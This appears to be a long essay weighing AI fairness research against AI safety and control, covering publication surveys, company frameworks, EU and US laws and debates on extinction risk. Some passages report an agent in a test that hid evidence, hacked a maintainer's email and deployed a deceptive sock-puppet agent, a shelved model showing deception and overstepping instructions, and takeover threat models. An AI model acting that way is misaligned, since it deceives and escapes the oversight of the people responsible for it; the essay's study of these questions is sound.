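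The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The turning point came between 2023 and 2024, when the number rose from 160 to 580. In 2025 safety overtook ethics, which had 1,213 papers (6.0%). The number of ethics papers also nearly quadrupled over the same period, and their share stayed between 5% and 7%, so safety did not grow at the expense of ethics at these conferences. Paper counts cannot show whether safety drew funding or political attention away from ethics, which worries many critics of safety research.

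The two fields also overlap in where they publish. Seven of the ten conferences are general ones on machine learning or language processing, and they published 97% of the safety papers and 66% of the ethics papers. The overlap comes mostly from ethics papers at these general conferences, since the three ethics conferences published only 63 safety papers in six years. The topics of the ethics papers also varied by venue. At NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, almost half of them were about privacy, while the ethics conferences had far more on governance, participation and accountability.

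Silva and Oduro found that only 11.3% of safety abstracts mentioned harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts. Automated metrics appeared in 94% of safety papers and 69% of ethics papers. Few papers in either field reported studies with people (about 1% of safety papers and around 10% of ethics papers) or drew on deployed systems (0.8% and around 5%).

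Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Of the 254 papers in the whole collection that focused on race, 55% appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of all papers. Silva and Oduro, who argue that AI cannot be safe while anti-Black racism goes unaddressed, take this as evidence that the field does not regard racial harm as a safety problem.

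### Which results depend on the definition of safety

The three surveys studied different things under the name of safety.

| Survey | What counted as safety | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | Work on making advanced AI robust, reliable and faithful to its intended purpose, including explainability | Who writes papers together |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | An earlier collection of peer-reviewed safety papers, plus work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers | Whether papers discuss or combine the two fields |
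| Silva and Oduro | Work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | Topics, evidence and harms in titles and abstracts |

Silva and Oduro chose the narrower definition of safety because company policies on catastrophic risk use it. They then compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers that appeared in both collections. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics, Silva and Oduro gave 81% the same label. But of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, only 27% met the narrower definition. Silva and Oduro classed another 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics.

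Many of the "safety researchers" in the collaboration network work on robustness, uncertainty or explanation, and may have no particular interest in loss of control. The 83.1% figure therefore shows that ethics researchers seldom write papers with a broad group of technical researchers, but it is much weaker evidence about their relations with people who study catastrophic risk.

How fast safety research appears to have grown also depends on how safety is defined. A broader definition would add papers on robustness and explainability, many of which concern older and simpler systems. Safety research would then start from a higher level in 2020, and its growth would probably look less sudden. The rapid growth was in research on highly capable models, especially language models. Few of these papers directly concerned catastrophe. Only 28 (1.3%) were mainly about controlling or detecting scheming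 systems, testing for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. However, the survey left out preprints and company reports, where much of that work appears.

The results on harm and race depend most on definitions. The instructions classified papers about social bias in language models as ethics unless they studied it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. Silva and Oduro admit that race research is therefore classified as ethics partly "by construction", and say they rest their argument instead on three measures they consider independent of the labels: how often safety papers mention race, what vocabulary abstracts use for racial harm, and where the papers appeared.

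Two of these measures are sound. Only 3 of the 254 papers on race described the harm in safety terms, and the conference that published a paper is a matter of record. The other measure, the count of eight, is low partly because of the definitions used to sort the papers. If the instructions move most papers on racial bias out of the safety group, few papers in that group will mention race.

The contrast between 11% and 78% has a similar problem, which the admission does not cover. The survey defined AI ethics as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, so we would expect most ethics abstracts to mention such harms. In safety papers, a reference to "harmful content" or catastrophic risk was not enough to count as a mention of harm to people. A paper about stopping a model from helping to build a biological weapon could therefore count as mentioning no harm to anyone, even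 though its purpose is to prevent mass deaths. The contrast does show that safety abstracts rarely identify particular groups of people who are at risk, but not that safety researchers care less about people.

Errors in labelling are a smaller concern. Silva and Oduro had a second language model label samples of the papers using the same instructions. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as ethics or safety, and 85% of the time on whether an abstract mentioned harm to people (kappa 0.70). The least reliable label was whether ethics or safety was a main aim of the paper. Agreement was again 85%, but kappa was only 0.46, because most papers passed and the models would often have agreed by chance. One of the two researchers then judged 131 disagreements and sided with the original label in 73%. Nobody checked for mistakes that both models made. Still, errors of this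 size could hardly produce a gap of 66 percentage points.

Roytburg and Miller similarly checked their language model's decisions about which papers belonged in the survey. Two people reviewed 120 of these decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. But the check did not cover the labels of safety, ethics and mixed, which came from counting keywords. In an earlier trial of that method, the safety keyword list wrongly flagged 41% of the papers it should have ignored, and the ethics list 56%.

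### Discrimination in company frameworks

Developers of the most capable models publish policies usually called frontier safety frameworks or responsible scaling policies. In these, a company commits to act if its tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. For example, it might promise not to release a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon until it has added stronger safeguards.

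The frameworks differ in name and structure but mostly cover the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to Silva and Oduro, most have no trigger for discrimination, so a company would not have to act under its framework if it found that its model gave worse answers to black users or put them at a disadvantage in housing or employment. They name two exceptions, from the chip maker NVIDIA and the Canadian language model developer Cohere. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary use without malicious intent, including discriminatory outcomes.

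Most frameworks leave discrimination out for a practical reason. Their triggers are levels of ability, and a model does not become discriminatory by becoming more capable. Whether it discriminates often depends on how a particular employer or bank uses it, which the developer may never see. A trigger for discrimination is still possible. For example, a developer could give its model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and commit to barring the model from recruitment if its ratings differed by more than a set amount. A company can also use human review instead of a numerical threshold, as NVIDIA's policy shows.

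Companies may test for bias even if their frameworks set no trigger for it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have published results on bias benchmarks when releasing models. In a framework, a company says beforehand what it will do about a dangerous capability, and outsiders can hold it to that. Companies usually make no such commitment about a poor score on a bias benchmark.

### The European Union's two sets of duties

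The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses and for general-purpose models. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit and law enforcement, areas where fairness researchers have done much of their work. The act requires developers of these systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It also requires human oversight, accuracy and robustness, so the high-risk rules combine fairness with ordinary safety engineering.

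The act's rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that build systems such as large language models. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. Systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights that could spread widely, so large-scale discrimination by a model could in principle qualify. Most company frameworks define the risks they cover more narrowly.

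The two sets of rules are now on different schedules. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. The high-risk rules were also due to start in August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed them. The National Law Review reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline. The high-risk rules now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and in August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

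For at least 16 months, then, the EU will be enforcing its rules on general-purpose models while its main AI rules on hiring and lending have yet to take effect. The European Commission gave a practical reason for the delay. It had asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the technical details of the high-risk rules, and they missed their August 2025 deadline. Without the standards, companies would not have known exactly what to do, and inspectors would not have known what to check. The delay therefore doesn't show that European lawmakers thought catastrophe mattered more than discrimination. Ordinary European laws against discrimination apply in the meantime.

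One part of the amendment may help fairness research. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the amendment gives developers more room to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. Privacy law can otherwise make this difficult, and a company cannot compare its error rates for different ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which group. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault in the health-care tool only because the hospital had recorded its patients' race.

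### American state laws

US states have dealt with the two concerns in separate laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers catastrophic risk. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A hiring system that discriminated against women would fall outside this definition, however many women it rejected.

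New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Laws like this make the contents of company frameworks more important, because having a framework is no longer purely voluntary for the developers they cover.

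Colorado instead addressed discrimination, passing SB 24-205 in 2024. The law would have required developers of AI systems, and organisations using them for important decisions about people, to take reasonable care to avoid "algorithmic discrimination", but it never took effect. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes the 2024 law's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, as calling it "pretty aggressive". Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations, and attempts to amend it failed in 2025. CFO Dive reports that Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to block it, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague.

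On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which no longer uses the disputed term. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the US privacy group EPIC, lists what the legislature removed, including the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirement that organisations using AI set up programmes to manage its risks. Older laws still prohibit discrimination in Colorado. The new act sets out how courts should divide the blame between a system's developers and users when someone sues, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

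The act replaces the old duty with rights for individuals from 1 January 2027. It covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care and essential public services. An organisation must tell people when software materially influences such a decision. If the result goes against them, the organisation has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. They can also correct false information and ask for a human review. The text of the act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires the reviewer to have the training and authority to overrule the decision, to look at the original evidence, and not to simply default to the software's output. But the organisation only has to offer a review where this is "commercially reasonable".

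Under these rights, a sick patient whom the hospital algorithm in the earlier example had passed over could perhaps ask for a review, and a doctor who read the full medical record might well overrule the score. The right to correct data would not have helped, because the cost records were accurate and the act does not extend this right to scores or predictions. The act also does not require anyone to compare black patients with white patients, which is how researchers discovered the problem. Individual rights work best against mistakes in single cases, while a bias that appears only across thousands of cases is easier to find if someone has a duty to look for it. The legislature removed the general duty to avoid such bias.

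California has similar rules on automated decisions in new regulations under its consumer privacy law. These also take effect on 1 January 2027 but apply to a different range of businesses, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). California therefore regulates both frontier models and automated decisions about individuals, but through separate laws.

### Public institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 with a remit ranging from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to the complete loss of human control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's priorities became serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It has continued to fund research on alignment and control, so the change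 largely removed fairness from its remit but kept loss of control.

The United States changed direction more sharply. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the parent agency of the US AI Safety Institute had sent the institute's outside research partners a new agreement, which no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In June the Department of Commerce turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess AI systems from rival countries.

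## Should fairness and interpretability come before long-term control?

The case for putting fairness and interpretability first would be strong if people were unlikely to lose control of AI for decades. Several published arguments for doing so rest on that assumption, and many date from 2023. In May of that year, AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The journal *Nature* replied in June with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics of the statement have made five main arguments, about distraction, evidence, whose harm counts, corporate power and the usefulness of work on present systems.

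### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the distraction argument from interviews, editorials and blog posts. In shortened form, it runs:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, and leads both companies and politicians to concentrate on future AI.
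2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, the computer scientists Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain how this might happen. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike. Societies spend little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is improbable and the money would have to come from more pressing problems.

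Swoboda and colleagues reply that the critics have not shown causation. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the simplest explanation is the success of ChatGPT, which attracted investors and alarmed safety researchers at the same time. Technology executives influenced policy long before people asked them about extinction. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible but see no reason to treat attention as fixed.

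The point about causes is good, but later events have weakened the evidence about politicians. California has since passed a law on catastrophic risk, and Britain has dropped bias from its AI institute's remit while keeping loss of control. These changes fit the distraction argument better than the 2024 bills did, though they don't prove it. Rules on discrimination also have their own opponents, as in Colorado.

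At most, a sound version of the argument would show that one concern draws attention away from the other. That is bad only if the other deserves the attention more, so the argument would not settle which concern should come first.

It also matters whether the two efforts compete for the same resources. The safety researcher Krakovna (2018) considered media attention, funding and talent in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* Competition was clearest for media attention, and Krakovna would have been happy to see journalists stop writing about superintelligence altogether, since most of the coverage was alarmist. There was less competition for funding because the main donors to research on advanced AI, such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk, would probably not have paid for other work. Krakovna described the funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap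 very much". There was also little competition for talent, because the field was still very small and someone who cares mainly about social justice is unlikely to be choosing between algorithmic bias and superintelligence.

This analysis still works well for donors with a fixed purpose, but less well inside a single organisation. A company funds safety research and work on current harms from one budget, and a government institute has one list of priorities. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson noted in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. The field is also much larger than it was in 2018, so Krakovna's point about its small size no longer holds.

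### An experiment on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and published their hypotheses in advance. Study 1 (February 2024) had 3,000 participants from the United States, Study 2 (May 2024) had 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and Study 3 (June 2024) had 4,800 from the United States. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

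Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

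The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* (Study 1) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* (Study 1) | +0.12 |
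| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible, as expected. If they had also distracted people, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen. Only the impact rating in Study 2 fell, and after correction the fall narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). In Study 3 the same rating rose slightly. The published p-value for that rise implies a confidence interval of about −0.18 to +0.40, which is hard to reconcile with a true fall of 0.42. However, the studies differed in some ways. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant in that study rated one statement about each kind of outcome, whereas those in Study 3 rated all of them.

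Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read. This is good evidence that a few alarming articles do not make the public indifferent to bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of repeated coverage, since participants read five headlines and answered immediately.

The experiment also cannot show what happens to funding or legislation, because participants rated each concern separately and did not have to choose between them. A foundation's director could give both discrimination and extinction eight out of ten, then spend the whole budget on one of them. A legislator could worry about both but have time for only one bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open the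 effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulation. To study those effects, researchers would need records of grants, staffing and parliamentary time, ideally from before and after an institution took up existential risk.

### Should documented harm come before conjecture?

The argument from evidence does not depend on any competition for attention:

1. Public bodies should deal with documented harms before conjectural ones.
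2. Discrimination by AI systems is documented, while loss of control is conjectural.
3. Therefore, public bodies should deal with discrimination first.

The hospital algorithm that passed over sick black patients shows how strong the evidence of discrimination can be. By contrast, Richards and colleagues argue that longer-range forecasts involve more and more unknowns, until nobody can usefully plan around them. They liken concern about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If a harm is infinite, any probability above zero makes it outweigh everything else, so priorities can no longer be debated.

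AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the social effects of automated systems, also objects to how the probabilities are estimated. Its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) points out that we can check the chance of a coin landing heads by tossing it repeatedly, but estimates of when human-level AI will arrive come from asking experts for their opinions about something unprecedented. Multiplying such an opinion by trillions of future lives gives an answer that looks precise but rests on very little knowledge.

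The philosopher Huw Price answered *Nature* in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) with a principle from risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. This principle applies even if the harm is finite and we count only people alive today. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing all of them, about 8 billion people. A programme that reduced the risk by a hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%, would save 800,000 lives on average. If the chance were one in a million, the same proportional reduction would save 80.

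As these invented figures show, the real disagreement is about how likely the risk is and whether research can reduce it. Price's principle refutes the claim that work on conjectural risks can always wait, but the value of the programme still varies ten-thousandfold with a probability that nobody can measure. A government that declines to estimate that probability and spends nothing has in effect treated the risk as negligible.

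Loi and colleagues also object that expected-value calculations leave no room for rights, which benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh. They are right that a small chance of catastrophe does not excuse present discrimination. A bank with a biased lending model must fix it, regardless of how a government divides its research budget. But the bank's duty does not determine whether a research council should give its next grant to fairness or control, and people who care about rights have good reason to prevent a takeover that would violate almost everyone's rights.

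The second premise has also become weaker. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports an example from Paul Christiano, who developed the method of training language models on human ratings. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. A maintainer of the software stood in its way. The agent hid evidence of what it had done, hacked the maintainer's email and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable.

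This was one incident, and Field reports Christiano's account of it. It does not show that an AI system could permanently escape human control. But it is a recorded case of an AI system deceiving the person responsible for stopping it, which is the sort of behaviour safety researchers had predicted.

### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe?

Some critics doubt that the people who rank AI risks are in a position to do so fairly. Their argument can be put this way:

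1. Deciding which risks count as catastrophic involves a judgement about whose suffering matters.
2. The people who define AI safety come from a narrow group, with traditions that have undervalued black people and others at the margins of society.
3. Therefore, their ranking of extinction above discrimination should not decide what comes first.

Silva and Oduro base their version in *Whose Safety?* on the work of the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter. According to Wynter, modern Western thought took the white bourgeois man as its model of a human being and defined everyone else by their distance from him. That model helped justify slavery and colonialism. Silva and Oduro argue that definitions of AI safety work similarly, by determining "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". On this view, racism against black people is already a catastrophe, and a field that classifies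 it as bias has misjudged its scale.

In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broadly human-level abilities) to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In the abstract, they argue that racist, sexist and other discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power under the guise of safety.

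In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson make a more limited claim. They consider the technical agenda of AI safety inadequate because a system's dangers depend on the people and institutions around it as well as on its design. This argument does not depend on the history of the field.

Losing control of AI would harm black people too. Extinction would affect everyone, and in any lesser catastrophe the people with the least money and power would probably have the least protection. The argument that a capable system would resist correction also has to be judged on its merits, whatever its origin, and Turing and Wiener worried about uncontrollable machines before most of these movements existed.

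But that reply does not refute the first premise. California's SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, so a medical tool that caused hundreds of deaths by overlooking sick patients one at a time would not qualify as a catastrophe. As Silva and Oduro say, then, the legal line does not follow severity alone. It excludes slow and scattered harm to anyone, though this exclusion most affects the groups that suffer most from such harm.

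Defenders of the usual ranking sometimes claim too much as well. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, Tegmark said that once everyone is extinct, all other issues "cease to even matter". The same is true of extinction by asteroid, yet almost nobody thinks asteroid defence should take precedence over every hospital and court. Tegmark's point is a reason to regard extinction as worse than other harms, but it doesn't show that preventing extinction should always come first.

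One of Gebru and Torres's arguments also supports people who fear losing control of AI. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose, but nobody can properly test the safety of something as undefined as AGI. If they are right, the sensible response is to build narrower systems, which would reduce both the danger of losing control and the harms they describe.

### Who gains from talk of extinction?

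The argument from power concerns the companies that build AI:

1. Warnings about extinction make these companies' products look powerful and give their executives a leading part in policy.
2. The rules that the executives propose would strengthen their own position.
3. Concentrated power is among the most serious dangers of AI.
4. Therefore, governments should not let such warnings set their priorities.

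Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue that the greatest risks of past technologies came from people who used them to gather power and wealth, and that the executives who signed the extinction statement were best placed to do that with AI. Loi and colleagues add that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to discuss, because profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. Discrimination, by contrast, can lead to lawsuits and expensive changes to products already in use.

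Richards and colleagues give limits on the open release of AI models as an example of a rule that could backfire. Such limits make sense if the aim is to stop an autonomous system from spreading, but they could also protect large companies from competition and make models harder for outsiders to inspect.

However, a warning can be true whatever the motives of the people who give it. Swoboda and colleagues observe that people from universities and civil society with no obvious financial interest also signed the extinction statement. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, so it would be unusual for an industry to exaggerate the dangers of its own. In 2024, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, which a company would be unlikely to do if it wanted to publicize those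 risks.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the proposal. Requiring every developer to hold a costly licence would favour the largest companies, because they could most easily afford it. New York's law on frontier models instead burdens the largest companies and exempts their smaller rivals. Concern about corporate power is a good reason to prefer the second kind of rule and to consult people outside the industry. But it does little to justify ignoring the risk, because a few companies in charge of systems that nobody could stop would hold the sort of power these critics fear.

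### Does useful work now prepare us for later risks?

The most constructive argument for the critics' order is that it would also help with the long term:

1. Work on fairness and interpretability helps people who deal with AI today.
2. The same work builds the methods and institutions that society will need for later risks.
3. Work aimed only at future superintelligence helps nobody until such systems exist.
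4. Therefore, fairness and interpretability should come first.

Lazar and colleagues ask why anyone should trust us to handle the risks of future AI if we will not do the hard work of addressing those already here. A regulator that has learned to inspect hiring software will have trained staff, legal powers and some experience of companies that withhold information. It would otherwise have to acquire all of these during an emergency. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further, arguing that present harms from AI may magnify other existential risks. If so, reducing those harms would directly lower the long-term danger. The paper is presented as a first step and does not estimate the size of this effect.

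Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument, which they call the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity only through human weaknesses such as carelessness, greed and poor regulation, and since we already have good reasons to correct these, there is little need to study takeovers by superintelligent machines. They reply that someone has to study such takeovers to find out which weaknesses matter most. Training doctors to question a risk score, for example, would do little to stop a company from giving an AI agent access to its own security controls.

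The larger difficulty is that people can learn from experience only if they survive their mistakes and can correct them, as they could with the hospital algorithm. Swoboda and colleagues argue that if superintelligent AI does threaten humanity's existence, people will probably get only one chance to respond correctly. Auditing lending software also doesn't teach people how to test a system that behaves well only while someone is watching, because a lending model does not try to mislead its auditor.

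So the second premise is true of only some work. Krakovna named interpretability and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) as problems that matter for both present and future systems. There is a stronger case for doing this work early than for work that serves only one concern, provided that the methods carry over to more capable systems. This has not yet been shown for interpretability. Most work on statistical fairness criteria does not serve both concerns, but the help it gives people today is reason enough to do it.

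### The case for putting control first

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has ranked long-term control above fairness. When *Rolling Stone* asked him in 2023 about the dangers of language models that Gebru had described in a research paper, he answered that machines might become much smarter than people and replace us as the dominant intelligence. Silva and Oduro quote him as calling this possibility "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

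This is hard to deny as a claim about severity, since displacement by machines could harm everyone permanently. But the best use of the next researcher or million dollars also depends on how likely the harm is, whether more work would reduce it, and how many people are already working on it.

Advocates of control research have often argued that it is neglected, and that an extra researcher achieves more where there are few others. This argument was strong when Krakovna wrote in 2018 but is harder to assess now. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy alone has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. Yet very few of the conference papers that Silva and Oduro classed as safety were mainly about catastrophe. Much of the money and effort in "safety" may therefore support research that has little to do with losing control.

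Neglect can also be a reason to favour fairness. Silva and Oduro found almost no safety papers that mentioned race, so a study of how safety methods affect black users could be more neglected than another study of how to make chatbots refuse dangerous requests. The same field may contain both well-studied and neglected problems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without arbitrary distinctions between kinds of harm. A funder who followed this advice would compare individual projects and would not need to rank fairness against control as whole fields.

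### Does "long-term" still fit?

A funder would still need a view on timing. In May 2023 Lazar and colleagues argued that most signatories of the extinction statement probably thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could predict, so more urgent risks should have priority. They added that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments.

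Some prominent researchers now expect the danger soon. In November 2026 Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the change or soon after.

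Christiano has also put the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview published the same week, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The two figures are compatible, because a system might have the power to take over and not use it. If both cover roughly the same period, they imply about a 30% chance of a takeover once such a system exists.

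These are one person's judgements, with no past cases to check them against, and the objection from Loi and colleagues about polling experts fully applies to them. Christiano has unusual experience, having led alignment work at OpenAI and safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. That would be costly for OpenAI, so the board seat supports the argument from power less than it might seem to.

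For anyone who accepts these estimates, the argument from urgency favors control research instead. A 10% chance of takeover within a year is more urgent than most items on any government's agenda, and control research cannot wait until fairness research is finished. Even if a takeover were a hundred times less likely than Christiano thinks, the chance of one within a year would be one in a thousand, far higher than most countries would accept from a nuclear power station.

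Problems of control have also begun to affect business decisions. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

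This decision weakens the premise that work on control helps nobody until superintelligence exists, though it is not evidence that Astra could have taken over anything. If a customer asks an agent to compare insurance policies, and it cancels the old one and hides the fact, the customer is harmed now. The tests that found Astra's faults were useful immediately, and OpenAI lost a product launch because of them. Only a year earlier, Loi and colleagues had written that long-term risks have no near-term financial consequences for companies.

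Other researchers doubt that events will move as fast as Christiano fears. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) classify the camps by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organisations need to change. Many AI executives take only AI's power seriously, and so do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. Another camp takes only the bottlenecks seriously and tries to protect existing institutions from disruption. Kapoor and colleagues want more work that takes both seriously.

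Narayanan was also one of the three who questioned how urgent extinction risk was in 2023. In the new position, Kapoor and colleagues still reject the idea that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, but they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They regard alignment as one of several defences and call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of them. A hospital that can keep working when its software fails is better prepared for a biased tool, a cyberattack or a misaligned agent, so building resilience reduces the need to choose between addressing present and future harms.

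Bottlenecks are less certain to stop a hostile system. Slow approval of new drugs delays a company that obeys the law, but a system that deceives its operators may not wait for permission. Richards and colleagues relied instead on physical limits, arguing that a superintelligence would need people to run mines, power stations and chip factories, and that the long transition to a fully automated economy would offer many checkpoints at which to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues think this underestimates a superintelligence, which could presumably persuade or manipulate people into supplying what it needed. They put more trust in checkpoints before such a system exists, above all the decision whether to build it.

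Experiments can address part of this disagreement. Forecasts of very rapid progress often assume that AI will soon do AI research by itself. When Kapoor and colleagues first tested leading agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. The researchers see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on long, messy ones. They plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models. If reviewers begin to accept the papers, it will be much harder to argue that loss of control is a distant problem.

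## Does interpretability research serve fairness, safety or both?

Some interpretability research serves both fairness and safety, especially methods for finding and changing what a model represents internally. Researchers have used such methods to reduce the influence of gender and race on a model's decisions, and hope to use similar ones to detect hidden goals. Some other work, such as explaining to applicants in plain language why a model refused them a loan, is valuable for fairness but of very little use to safety researchers.

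### One refusal, two explanations

Suppose a bank uses a large neural network to decide on loans. The bank rejects an applicant and tells her that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. If the bank's records include a debt she has already repaid, she can ask for a correction. If the records are accurate, she knows how much debt to pay off before she applies again.

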